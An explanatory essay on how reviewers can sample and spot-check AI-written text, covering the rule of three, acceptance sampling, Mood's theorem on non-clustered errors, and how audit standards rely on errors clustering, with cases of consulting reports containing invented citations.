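# Sampling and Spot-Checking AI Output When Errors Do Not Cluster

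## What does a clean sample tell a reviewer?

Spot-checking means examining part of a body of work and drawing a conclusion about all of it. Auditors do it with ledger entries, food inspectors with shipments and editors with the facts in a manuscript. People now do it with text written by large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), because checking everything takes too much work. The arithmetic is simple, but reviewers bring habits from checking one another's work, and those habits may not suit text whose errors are distributed differently.

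Suppose an AI model drafts a report that contains 1,000 checkable claims (figures, dates, citations and quotations). A reviewer has time to check only 50 of them, and all 50 are correct.

Fortune (2025) described a 237-page study that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government at a price of $290,000. A researcher noticed that it cited academic papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. In a revised version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model to help create the study, and said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. Its Australian firm had to refund part of the fee.

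A *unit* is the smallest thing that the reviewer marks right or wrong. In the example it is a claim; elsewhere it might be a citation, a ledger entry or a line of code. The *error rate* is the share of units that are wrong, and a *clean sample* is one in which the reviewer found no error. The choice of unit matters because the error rate applies only to that unit. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) uses the case of a proofreader who has read some pages of a book without finding a typo. When a reader asked whether 200 clean sentences were as good as 200 clean pages, Cook replied that the percentage is the same, but it is the chance of a typo in a sentence in one case and in a page in the other. Likewise, the reviewer in our example has learned about the error rate for claims. If each page of the report holds ten claims, an error rate of 1% per claim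 could still put errors on as many as one page in ten.

It also matters how she picked the 50. In a *random sample*, every unit had a known chance of selection; she could get one by numbering the claims and letting a computer choose. In a *judgement sample*, the reviewer picks units by convenience, habit or suspicion, such as the first three pages or the figures that looked odd. Derks's textbook for auditors, *Audit Sampling*, makes the same distinction between statistical sampling, which rests on probability theory, and nonstatistical sampling, which rests on the auditor's professional judgement and involves no statistical inference. The statistician W. Edwards Deming wrote in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) that if an auditor uses a judgement sample to estimate how often an error occurs in a class of accounts, the estimate is "worth no more than the reputation of the man that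 signs the report", because only that man's judgement sets limits on how far off it may be. A comment under Cook's post gives the example of an author who edits the early chapters harder than the late ones, which will mislead anyone who checks from the front. All the figures below assume a random sample.

*Clustered errors* occur together, so finding one makes others more likely in the same document, topic or period. *Scattered errors* are isolated, so checking one unit gives no evidence about the units around it. Suppose a report has 20 chapters of 50 claims each, and 20 of its claims are wrong. If all 20 are in the chapter on pension law, a reviewer who finds one has good reason to read the rest of that chapter closely. If they are scattered, she has no more reason to distrust the neighbouring claims than any others in the report. A *quality cue* is a visible sign, such as clumsy prose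 or untidy records, from which a reviewer infers errors she has not seen. Cues are useful only to the extent that visible faults and hidden errors occur together.

After finding no errors in 50 sampled claims, a reviewer might conclude that the error rate is low, that this report has no errors, or that the person or AI that wrote it is reliable. It is easy to move from one conclusion to the next, but the sample supports some of them much better than others.

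### What 50 clean claims support

If 50 checks find no errors, the obvious estimate of the error rate is zero. The usual formula for a margin of error then gives plus or minus zero, which would mean that 50 checks prove the error rate is zero. Statisticians call this the zero-numerator problem, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the standard formula fails in this case. The common remedy is the *rule of three*, which takes only a few lines to derive.

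Let p be the true error rate. A claim drawn at random is right with probability 1 − p, and n such claims are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean sample becomes. So one looks for the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is −2.996, or nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

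For 50 clean claims, the bound is 3/50, or 6% (5.8% without the approximations). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A complication that has not occurred in a series of n patients may still occur in the next patient, and 3/n is an upper bound on how often it happens. The paper gives the formula for samples of more than 30.

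The 95% means that if the true error rate were above 6%, fewer than one in twenty random samples of 50 claims would come out clean. It does not by itself mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 6%, because that probability also depends on what the reviewer believed beforehand. Cook shows that a reviewer who started out thinking every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely ends up with nearly the same bound. Her best single guess after 50 clean claims is then 1 in 52, about 2%, or some 18 errors among the 950 claims she has not read. Hardly anyone starts out knowing so little, though. A reviewer who knows roughly how often a model's earlier reports went wrong should take that into account when interpreting a clean sample, and this is what "informative priors" refers to in the title of Winkler and colleagues' paper.

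So the first conclusion, that the error rate is low, holds if "low" means under about 6%. For a report of 1,000 claims, the limit is 56 wrong ones, which would make it a bad report for many purposes.

The upper bound that a clean sample puts on the error rate hardly depends on the length of the report. In *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, a 2007 paper on checking election results, Aslam, Popa and Rivest compare sampling to taking a handful of well-mixed sand in which a fraction of the grains are black. The chance of picking up a black grain is about the same whether the sand comes from a cup or a beach. Fifty clean claims from a report of 100,000 therefore support the same 6% bound, which here allows for up to 6,000 errors. For the same reason, they reject rules that set the sample as a percentage of the whole, such as the 1% audit that California required of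 its elections. A 1% sample is likely to catch a problem only if there are about 300 or more bad units.

The second conclusion, that the report has no errors at all, gets far less support. Suppose that five of the 1,000 claims are wrong, a rate of 0.5%. The sample misses all five only if each of them happens to lie among the 950 claims that the reviewer left alone. The chance of that is

(950/1000) × (949/999) × (948/998) × (947/997) × (946/996) ≈ 0.77

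About 77% of the time, she will see a clean sample even though the report has five errors. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service plans its sampling with a simpler formula. Its *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) gives the chance of finding at least one violation as 1 − (1 − v)^n, where v is the violation rate and n is the number of samples. For 50 checks at a rate of 0.5%, that is 22%, compared with 23% by the exact method. The results differ slightly because the simpler formula allows the same unit to be sampled twice.

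How many checks would be enough? Aslam and colleagues wanted a formula that an election official could work out on a pocket calculator. To have a chance c of meeting at least one of b bad units among N, one needs about

(N − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/b))

checks, rounded up. They prove that the answer is never too small, and in their tests it was never more than one too large. For N = 1,000, b = 5 and c = 0.95 the first factor is 998 and the second 0.4507, which makes 450 checks. Applied to other numbers of errors, the two calculations give the following.

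| Wrong claims among 1,000 | Chance that 50 random checks find none of them | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950 |
| 5 | 77% | 450 |
| 10 | 60% | 258 |
| 20 | 35% | 138 |
| 50 | 7% | 57 |

If the report has a single error, as in the top row, the reviewer must check 95% of the claims to have a 95% chance of finding it, so sampling saves her almost no work. To rule out any error, she has to check all 1,000, as Aslam and colleagues point out for elections and fraud. Even the 450 checks in the second row only give her a good chance of finding at least one of the five errors. She would then know that the report has errors, but would most likely still have to find some of the others.

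A small random sample is likely to expose a report with many errors, but it can easily miss the errors in a report with few. *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, a Swedish news article in Dagens PS, covered a report on AI in African farming by the consulting firm Accenture. The report had been public for a year when the company GPTZero went through its 89 sources and judged 15 to be invented or pieced together from several real ones. At that rate, 17%, a random check of 10 sources would have missed every bad one about 14% of the time, and a check of 20 less than 2% of the time, so an afternoon's work would probably have exposed the problem. Accenture blames human mistakes and denies that AI produced the errors. GPTZero, which sells tools for finding such sources, concedes that its analysis does not prove that AI wrote the text.

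### From the report to its writer

The third conclusion is about the writer, and even checking all of the output would not settle it. Deming distinguished two kinds of study. An *enumerative* study informs a decision about the material at hand, as when a buyer tests samples from a shipload of ore to decide what that shipload is worth. An *analytic* study informs a decision about the process that produced the material, as when a farmer compares two varieties of wheat to choose next year's seed. His test for telling them apart is whether a complete check would settle the question. Assaying all the ore would settle the buyer's, within the limits of the assay, but measuring every ear of this year's wheat would not settle the farmer's, because next year's weather will be different.

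By that test, "the rate is low" and "there are no errors" are enumerative conclusions when they concern this one report, and "the writer is reliable" is an analytic one. If the reviewer checked all 1,000 claims and found every one correct, she would know that this report had no errors, but not how the same model will do next month on another subject with other instructions. Deming held that nobody can calculate the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic problem, because the conditions of future use are never quite those of the test. He quoted a letter in which a large airline assured him that nine of its new aircraft would have flown 1,250 hours of tests "under all conditions" before they entered service, and asked how past tests could cover all the conditions to come. He thought that only knowledge of the subject could make up for the difference between test conditions and future ones.

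Reviewers know a great deal about how human writers go wrong. An editor who checks 50 facts and finds them all correct thinks the writer is careful, and careful people tend to be careful on the next page too. She can't infer that from the sample alone; she also relies on long experience with people's mistakes. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2025, security technologist Schneier and data scientist Sanders described that experience and argued that it fails for AI. They wrote that people make mistakes at the edges of what they know. We expect these mistakes to cluster, so someone who makes one calculus mistake will probably make others, and we expect mistakes to vary with fatigue and distraction. People who are weak at calculus will also often admit it when asked.

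They argue that LLMs make mistakes "at seemingly random times, without any clustering around particular topics", and are as confident when wrong as when right. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. A business that wants a model's advice therefore needs to check that the model understands what makes a product profitable, and also be sure that it "won’t forget what money is".

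If errors do not cluster, fifty correct claims give a reviewer no reason to trust the fifty-first, and she can't use the quality of the text to decide where to look for errors. The Accenture report places Ghana 47th in an index of how ready governments are for AI, but the index itself ranks Ghana 141st. Whether a person or an AI made the error, it shows how little a wrong claim need stand out, since the sentence would read equally well with either number.

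Schneier and Sanders offered this as an observation, without measurements, and some of their other remarks partly conflict with it. They mention that some models seem to remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, and that models favor words that were common in their training data, so they may guess a familiar place name when the right answer is an exotic one. Either tendency would make errors cluster, in the middle of long inputs or around obscure subjects. Their essay also described "the current crop" of models at the start of 2025. When Schneier reposted it on his blog, a reader named Ray Dillinger warned that models trained two years later would make different mistakes in different proportions, so anyone who adapts to one generation's errors would have to keep adapting.

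Measurement is needed to tell whether the claim is true, and it is also unclear whether sampling depends on it at all. A reviewer may use a sample to estimate an error rate or to sort good documents from bad, and the two uses need not require the same assumptions.

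## Does sampling theory need errors to cluster?

A reviewer can use a sample for *estimating*, which means learning the error rate of a report or of the process that writes the reports. Pollsters use samples this way, and it works whether or not errors cluster. She can also use a sample for *sorting*, which means deciding which documents can pass and which need a full check, as a customs officer does when he opens one crate and then waves the lorry through. This works only if errors cluster. The difference is easy to overlook because the same 50 checks can serve both purposes.

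### Estimating an error rate

The report in the earlier example has 20 chapters with 50 claims each, and its 20 errors are either all in the pension chapter or scattered. The reviewer has a computer pick 50 of the 1,000 claims at random. Each wrong claim has a 5% chance of being picked, so on average she finds one error in her 50 claims, which matches the true error rate of 2%. Her chance of finding none is 35% whether the errors are clustered or scattered, because moving errors to other places on the list of claims doesn't change how many the computer is likely to pick.

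The arrangement of errors starts to matter when the reviewer samples whole blocks of text, which she may want to do because neighbouring claims often share a source or a subject and are quicker to check together. Suppose she picks one chapter at random and checks all 50 of its claims. If the errors are scattered, this is like checking any other 50 claims, and she again has a 35% chance of finding none. If all the errors are in the pension chapter, she has a 95% chance of finding none and a 5% chance of finding 20 and estimating the error rate at 40%. The method is unbiased, because her estimates would average 2% over all the chapters she might have drawn, but each estimate would be far off.

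Statisticians measure clustering with the *intraclass correlation*, r, which measures how alike units in the same group are. It is 0 when errors are scattered and 1 when every page is either entirely right or entirely wrong. If the overall error rate is p and a reviewer has found a wrong claim, the chance that another claim from the same page is wrong is p + r(1 − p). With p = 2% and r = 0.1, finding one error raises that chance from 2% to about 12%, while finding a correct claim lowers it only to 1.8%. So even where errors cluster, one correct claim is very weak evidence about the other claims on its page.

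The cost to the estimate follows from adding up variances. If a page has m claims, the number of errors on it has the variance m × p(1 − p) when the claims are independent. Correlation adds a term r × p(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of claims on the page. The total is

m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of claims checked by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would provide the same precision. Suppose the reviewer draws 20 pages at random from a very long report and checks all 25 claims on each, or 500 claims. With r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so her 500 claims provide the same precision as about 147 independent ones. The equivalent number is 500 when r = 0 and only 20 when r = 1, because when r = 1 the other 24 claims on a page add no information after the first.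 At a true error rate of 2%, the usual 95% margin is about ±1.2 percentage points for 500 independent claims and ±2.3 points for 147.

She can recover most of the lost precision by spreading her checks over more pages. Checking five claims from each of 100 pages also gives 500 claims, but the design effect is then only 1.4, so the sample is as informative as 357 independently sampled claims. Scattered errors therefore make an error rate easier to estimate, because she can check claims in whatever blocks are convenient without losing precision.

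### Mood's theorem

Factories have used *acceptance sampling* for about a century. An inspector draws a few items from each *lot*, such as a pallet or a truckload, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on what she finds. A document can be treated as a lot whose items are claims, so an editor who approves an article after checking a few of its facts is doing acceptance sampling.

In *On the Dependence of Sampling Inspection Plans Upon Population Distributions* (1943), the statistician Alexander Mood identified a case in which a sample cannot be used to judge the rest of a lot. If defects arise independently of one another and at a constant, known rate, the number of defects in the sample is independent of the number in the remainder, so finding few or many defects in the sample does not change how many to expect in the remainder.

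For example, someone tosses 100 fair coins and covers them with a cloth. A second person lifts a corner and sees 20 of them. However many heads she sees, she should still expect 40 among the other 80.

The algebra is just as short. Let the document have N claims, of which the reviewer checks n, and let each claim be wrong with probability p regardless of the others. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways of choosing k things from n. The probability of k errors in the sample and t errors in the remainder is then

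[C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)] × [C(N − n, t) × p^t × (1 − p)^(N − n − t)]

The first bracket is the probability of k errors in the sample, and the second is the probability of t errors in the remainder. Since k does not appear in the second bracket, knowing k does not change the probability of t.

When errors are independent and their rate is constant and known, the number found in a sample doesn't change how many to expect in the rest of the document. This is true even though a finished document contains a fixed number of errors, so that each one found leaves one fewer for the remainder. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ... A Response*, reached this result by starting from a lot with a fixed number of defects, letting the inspector draw items without putting any back, and averaging over all the numbers of defects that the lot might have had. An error in the sample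 uses up one of the document's errors, but it also suggests that the document had more of them than usual to begin with, and these two effects cancel exactly. They don't cancel if the inspector knows the total. If every document had exactly two errors, for example, a clean sample would mean that both were in the part she had not read.

The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* gives an example in which lots of 50 items are 4% defective on average, with the defects distributed among the lots by chance. An inspector takes five items from each lot and accepts the lot if all five are good. She rejects 18.5% of the lots, and the lots she accepts are 3.6% defective.

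That small improvement comes entirely from the five items she looked at. The other 45 items in an accepted lot are still 4% defective, which means 1.8 defective items on average, or 3.6% of the lot of 50. Once the inspector had removed the defective items found in their samples, the rejected lots were on average about as good as the accepted ones. About 84% of the accepted lots still contain at least one defective item (1 − 0.96^45). According to the textbook, people who write such plans without statistical analysis often allow no defects in the sample "under the illusion that if the sample is perfect, the lot will be perfect".

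The textbook states that its example assumes either a stable production process or a product that was mixed well before being divided into lots. Mixing illustrates what Mood's theorem assumes. If a factory has one bad machine and each lot comes from a single machine, a sample from a lot provides evidence about the machine, and so about the rest of the lot. If all the output is mixed in one drum before being divided into lots, the defects remain, but the lots differ only by chance.

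Correcting the errors found in a sample helps however the errors are arranged. Kinney (1990) gives the example of an inspector who checks two eggs from a carton of a dozen, k of which are bad, and replaces only the bad eggs in the sample. On average, 5k/6 bad eggs remain, because checking a sixth of the carton removes an average of a sixth of the bad eggs.

### Two worlds with the same error rate

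Two hypothetical worlds can illustrate how much clustering matters to a reviewer who sorts documents. In both, she receives documents of 100 claims each, checks 20 randomly chosen claims in each document, and knows which world she is in. Overall, 2% of claims are wrong in both worlds. In world A, every claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest. In world B, 80% of documents have no errors, and in the other 20% each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong.

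Before she checks anything, she should expect 1.6 errors in the 80 claims she won't check. In world A, that expectation stays at 1.6 whatever her check finds, because world A meets the conditions of Mood's theorem.

In world B, a clean sample is good evidence that the document is one of the flawless ones. A bad document passes 20 checks with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, whereas a flawless one always passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a document with a clean sample is bad is

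(0.2 × 0.12) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.12) ≈ 0.03

A bad document has eight errors on average in the 80 unread claims, so if she finds no errors in her sample, the expected number in the unread claims falls from 1.6 to about 0.24. If she finds one error, the document must be bad, and she should expect eight more.

Now suppose she reads the rest of each document whose sample contained an error, and passes the others. The last two rows of the table show how she would do over many documents.

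| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with no errors at all | 13% | 80% |
| Errors expected in the 80 unread claims, before sampling | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The same, after a clean sample | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| The same, after one error in the sample | 1.6 | 8 |
| Chance that the 80 unread claims are all correct, after a clean sample | 20% | 97% |
| Share of all claims she ends up reading | 47% | 34% |
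| Share of all errors she finds | 47% | 90% |

In world A she reads 47% of the claims and finds 47% of the errors. She could have had the same result by reading that many claims at random, without using what she found to decide what to read next. In world B she reads a smaller share of the claims and finds nearly all of the errors.

The intraclass correlation in world B is only about 0.08, though its errors may look extremely clustered. (After one error, the chance that another claim in the document is wrong rises from 2% to 10%, which matches the formula above: 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.98 ≈ 0.10.) A correlation this small is enough for sorting documents if the sample from each is large enough. With only five checks per document, a clean sample in world B would reduce the errors expected in the other 95 claims from 1.9 to 1.2, which makes it far less useful than a larger one.

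The same r decides both how much a block sample loses in estimating and how much a sample can do in sorting. The covariance between the number of errors in the sample and the number in the remainder is

n(N − n) × r × p(1 − p)

which is zero when r is zero. So a reviewer cannot have it both ways. If the claims in a document are so unlike one another that 20 of them are worth a full 20 independent checks of the error rate, those 20 say nothing about the other 80 that she did not already know. If they do say something about the other 80, it is because they partly repeat one another.

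### When the rate is unknown

Mood's theorem requires a known error rate, which a reviewer who has just started using a model does not have, so a sample does change what she should expect of the remainder. Suppose she starts by considering every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, as in Cook's calculation, then checks 20 of the 100 claims in the first document and finds no errors. Her best guess at the rate drops from 50% to 1 in 22, or 4.5%, and the number of errors she expects in the other 80 claims drops from 40 to 3.6.

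She is estimating the model's error rate, even though she has looked at only one document. If she believes that all the model's documents share one rate, her new guess of 4.5% applies just as much to the next document, which she has not read. The sample therefore gives her no reason to trust the unread claims in this document more than those in any other.

She also learns less about a shared rate from each new sample as her record grows. Suppose she has checked 20 claims in each of 100 documents and found 40 errors among the 2,000. The expected number of errors in the unread part of the next document is then 1.64. If she checks 20 claims in that document and all are correct, the expected number falls to 1.62. She is now practically in world A, because she knows the rate well and another sample barely changes her estimate.

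Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, did a similar calculation for a factory that has received a million parts from one supplier and found three of them defective. Without inspection, a new lot of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 260 parts and finding them all good raises this to 99.7%, and reaching 99.9% takes 760 inspections. Almost all of the gain comes from having fewer uninspected parts, since 260 more good parts hardly change a record of a million. Baudin assumed that the supplier's performance stays the same and concluded that inspecting samples of incoming parts was not worth the effort at this level of quality.

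The reviewer can also pool samples over many documents to learn which kind of world she is in, which she can't learn from a single sample. A clean sample is common in both worlds (67% of the time in A, 82% in B), so one clean sample is only weak evidence for B. But after 1,000 documents with 20 checks each, she could expect the following counts.

| Errors in the sample of 20 | Documents in world A | Documents in world B |
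|---|---|---|
| None | 668 | 824 |
| One | 272 | 54 |
| Two or more | 60 | 122 |

Both columns add up to about 400 errors in 20,000 checks, so the estimated rate is the same. They differ in how often errors turn up together in one document. If she has noted which document each error came from, she can estimate this from her own records and so find out whether sorting can work.

### What quality control made of the theorem

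In his 1950 textbook *Some Theory of Sampling*, Deming used Mood's theorem to argue against acceptance sampling, and recommended checking either everything or nothing, depending on the costs. Puntel (1995) examined the dispute in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a master's thesis for a manufacturer of car air-conditioning compressors that no longer trusted its own sampling plan. Puntel accepted that if all lots are of the same quality, the lots a plan accepts will be no better than the ones it rejects. But he objected that Deming's rule needs an accurate defect rate, which a company can get only by inspecting, and that the company has to keep estimating the rate because there is no reason to expect it to stay constant.

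His other objection is weaker. He thought the theorem counted equally against control charts, on which a factory plots the defects in successive samples. The factory uses the chart to estimate the defect rate and check whether it has changed. The theorem assumes a constant rate, so it has no bearing on that question. Barnett's derivation supports the same conclusion by showing that samples drawn from lots follow exactly the same distribution as samples drawn directly from the process, so a chart can use either.

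Even if the sample is independent of the remainder, it contains information about the lot, because the lot includes the sample. Allison and Ude had taken the theorem to mean the opposite in an article in the magazine *Quality Australia*. Barnett replied that they had "got it all wrong", and added that this had happened to him too. An inspector who has found k defects knows that the lot has at least k, and she should expect k + (N − n)p in all. Her uncertainty about the total, measured as a variance, falls by the fraction n/N. If she checks 20 claims out of 100, she removes 20% of it but learns nothing about the other 80 claims.

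Even that disappears if she corrects what she finds. Barnett considered an inspector who replaces each defective item with a tested good one. The only defects left are then in the items she didn't inspect, and the number she found doesn't indicate how many there are. Editors are normally in this position, because an editor who finds a wrong date corrects it. If errors are scattered at a known rate, an article in which she corrected three mistakes is now as good as one in which she found none. Most editors would trust the second article more, and in world B they would be right.

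In 1982, two industrial engineers, Case and Keats, examined how the sample relates to the rest of the lot under five assumptions about how defects vary from lot to lot. Under the *binomial* assumption, which is Mood's case of independent defects at one constant rate, they found sampling "useless and inappropriate". That is correct for sorting but too sweeping for sampling in general, because the assumption may be false and someone has to notice when it is.

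The Danish statistician Anders Hald gave this last point the most weight. In *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, Hald (1978) agreed that a producer whose process always ran at one constant, acceptable defect rate should pass every lot without inspection. But sooner or later a process goes out of control and turns out poor lots until somebody notices. Hald called these lots outliers and treated sampling as insurance against them, with the cost of sampling every lot and rejecting some normal ones as the premium. *Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs*, an earlier report from his institute in Copenhagen, adds that a producer who stops sampling because he believes the rate is constant loses his ongoing check on that belief.

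Acceptance sampling protects against bad lots only because defects cluster in time. A process that goes wrong produces a run of bad lots, and a sample from one of them is likely to reveal the problem. If a producer's bad items were always isolated, there would be no unusually bad lots to catch. Wheeler (2014), in *The Truth About Acceptance Sampling, Part 1*, stresses that judging a lot from a sample means extrapolating from measured product to unmeasured product. In a comment under the article, he described a plant that made 72,000 pieces every half hour, sampled six, and rejected the whole batch if any of the six was bad. Wheeler said they had "essentially rolled the dice". With a steady 1% of bad pieces, the plant would reject about 6% of its batches, and those would be no worse than the ones it kept. But if a machine started spoiling half its output, a sample of six would reveal it about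 98% of the time.

Another defence of acceptance sampling does not depend on telling good lots from bad. NIST, the US standards institute, quotes Harold Dodge, one of the method's inventors, who wrote in 1942 that it was meant both to protect the consumer and to encourage producers to control their own processes. Puntel thought the effect on producers was probably much more important, since a supplier whose lots are rejected more often will either improve his production or lose the customer. A supplier can feel that pressure even if the rejected lots are no worse than the accepted ones, because a higher defect rate still means more rejections.

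Hald thought most factories were not in Mood's position. In his experience, the defect rate usually varied from lot to lot even under normal conditions, so most records fitted a *beta-binomial* distribution, in which each lot has its own rate and the rates spread around an average. Inspection then has to sort unsatisfactory lots out of normal production as well as catch outliers, which changes how much sampling is worthwhile. Under one standard type of plan, the best sample size for large lots grows only with the logarithm of the lot size if the normal rate is constant. If the rate varies and some normal lots are bad enough to reject, it grows with the lot size to the power of two thirds, so a lot 1,000 times as large justifies a sample about 100 times as large.

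Hald also asked why the plans that Dodge and his colleague Harry Romig had designed for a constant normal defect rate had nevertheless worked rather well. Part of his answer was that few lots from normal production were bad enough to matter, and that costs do not depend much on the exact sample size. In his example, with 5% of lots beyond the tolerated limit, the older plans were at least 94% as efficient as the best possible ones for small and medium lots. So an inspector could be wrong about how defects were distributed and lose little efficiency. But this finding applied to sample sizes in factories whose lots did differ, and Hald's evidence that they differed was his own experience of manufacturing records. For any other kind of producer, someone would have to check the records again to see whether lots differ.

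## Which rules of financial auditing assume that errors cluster?

In financial auditing, the lots are accounts and the records are ledgers. Auditing standards set out the work step by step, so we can see which steps depend on errors clustering.

An auditor must form an opinion on whether a company's financial statements contain a *material misstatement*, an error or fraud large enough to matter to the people who rely on them. She examines the company's *controls*, which are its safeguards against error, such as a rule that a manager approves every payment. Each failure by staff to follow such a rule is a *deviation*. She also carries out *tests of details* on the entries, for example by comparing a recorded sale with the invoice.

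In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its *AS 2315* covers sampling, and its *AS 2201* covers the audit of controls. Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), in which ISA 330 covers the auditor's response to identified risks and ISA 530 covers sampling. The table takes its wording of ISA 530 from *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), issued by Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC).

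| Step | Operative words | Use | Needs errors to cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risk | "focus more of his or her attention on the areas of highest risk" (AS 2201) | Sorting | Yes |
| Test controls | "The deviation rate in the sample is the auditor's best estimate" (AS 2315) | Estimating | No |
| Cut detailed testing where controls look sound | "ordinarily allows the auditor to reduce the amount of audit work" (AS 2201) | Sorting | Yes |
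| Sample the entries | "all items in the population should have an opportunity to be selected" (AS 2315) | Estimating | No |
| Follow up a common cause | "identify all items in the population that possess the common feature" (ISA 530) | Sorting | Yes |
| Project the errors found | "shall project misstatements found in the sample to the population" (ISA 530) | Estimating | No |
| Decide | the projected total "should be compared with the tolerable misstatement" (AS 2315) | Estimating | No |

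### The steps that estimate

An auditor tests a control to learn how often the staff failed to follow it. In an example from the PCAOB, she could accept a deviation rate of up to 5% without changing her view of the control. If she finds no deviations in a sample of 60, she may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. This is the rule of three again, since 3/60 is 5%. If she finds two or more, she may conclude that the risk is too high. The arithmetic supports that too, because a control that fails 5% of the time would produce two or fewer deviations in 60 about 42% of the time.

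Projection does the same for amounts of money. In another of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements totaling $3,000 in those 50 items. She multiplies by 20 to project an overstatement of $60,000. She then adds the errors from any items she chose to check in full and compares the total with the *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error she could accept in that account. If the limit is $50,000, a projected error of $10,000 leaves a comfortable margin, but one close to $50,000 does not.

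With a random sample, neither calculation depends on where the errors are. Both sets of standards also permit *haphazard* selection, in which the auditor picks items by hand without following a system. This is less risky when errors are scattered, because if wrong entries look like all the others and can turn up anywhere, she won't favour either right or wrong ones. But if most of the errors are in barely legible invoices from one warehouse, an auditor who tends to skip illegible papers will miss them. She can't tell from the sample which situation she is in, so random selection is still the safer choice.

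The auditor's final decision concerns the balance she sampled, and the sample gives her the estimate she needs. She would be wrong to use such samples to choose between balances produced by one steady process, such as the accounts of 40 subsidiaries whose entries a single AI system posts with the same known error rate. By Mood's theorem, the unread entries would have the same expected error rate in every account, whatever the samples showed.

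### Checking less where controls look sound

Before the auditor samples any entries, she has to decide how many to check. The PCAOB gives a simple model for this:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the *audit risk* that she is prepared to run, which is the chance that an error as large as the tolerable misstatement is still undetected when she has finished. IR is the *inherent risk*, or how prone the item is to such an error before anyone guards against it. CR is the *control risk*, the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch the error. AP is the chance that *analytical procedures* and similar tests miss it too (an analytical procedure might compare this year's interest costs with the size of the company's loans). TD is the chance she can then allow that her test of details misses it, and solving for it gives

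TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

The PCAOB warns that this formula is incomplete, but some auditors find it useful for planning. If audit risk is 5%, inherent risk is 100% and analytical procedures provide no help, an auditor who puts no trust in the controls may allow her test of details a 5% chance of missing the error. If she thinks the controls would stop nine such errors in ten, she may allow a 50% chance.

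Suppose an error of that size would mean that 5% of the entries are wrong. The probability that a sample of n entries contains no wrong ones is then 0.95^n, and the sample size she needs is the smallest n for which this probability is at most TD.

| Chance that the controls miss the error | Chance that the test of details may miss it | Entries to check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 59 |
| 50% | 10% | 45 |
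| 30% | 17% | 35 |
| 10% | 50% | 14 |

She can save three quarters of the work if the controls are as good as she thinks, but if they stop nothing, her 14 checks leave a 49% chance of missing the error.

An auditor who checks 14 entries in one account and 59 in another because the second has weaker controls is assuming that errors cluster in badly controlled accounts. This clustering is between accounts, so the rule would still work if errors were scattered within each account, as long as the badly controlled accounts had more of them. It fails if the error rate doesn't depend on the controls.

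Whether a control was followed is also a separate question from whether the entry is right. The PCAOB points out that a payment without the required approval may still be a proper payment, so a given rate of deviations normally leads to a lower rate of errors. But a manager can also approve every payment on time and never notice a wrong amount. Suppose a company has a language model fill in ledger entries from invoices, and each entry carries a source, a time and an approval. The auditor would find that the control operated every time, but she would have little evidence that the approver could spot a plausible wrong figure. The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking about it, observing it, inspecting the documents, and repeating the check oneself. Only repeating the check would be likely to reveal this problem.

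AS 2201 also bars an inference in the other direction. An auditor who finds no errors in her tests of details may not conclude from this that a control works; she has to test the control directly. She may still consider the result when deciding how much testing the control needs. However low she judges the risk to be, she must carry out *substantive procedures* (tests of details or analytical procedures) on every relevant part of the accounts.

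Much of the rest of AS 2201 also has auditors sort their work by risk. Auditors may test a control less if it passed in earlier years, and may leave out business units that present no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement. A history of errors in an account counts as a sign of higher risk. But the PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them, which gives some protection when the sorting is wrong.

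### Evidence from real accounting errors

Audit records are awkward to use for testing whether errors cluster where controls are weak. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* reviews about twenty years of "error studies", whose data came mainly from errors that auditors had detected and recorded in their working papers.

Such records can make errors look more clustered than they are. An auditor who follows the table above checks 59 entries where she distrusts the controls and 14 where she trusts them. If 2% of entries are wrong in both places, she will record an average of 1.2 errors in the first and 0.3 in the second. A researcher who counts errors per account would find about four times as many around weak controls, only because the auditor checked about four times as many entries there. Dividing by the number of entries checked removes this distortion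 if the auditor picked them at random, but not if she picked suspicious ones. Working papers also leave out errors that the auditor looked at but did not recognise, which matter most when wrong entries look right.

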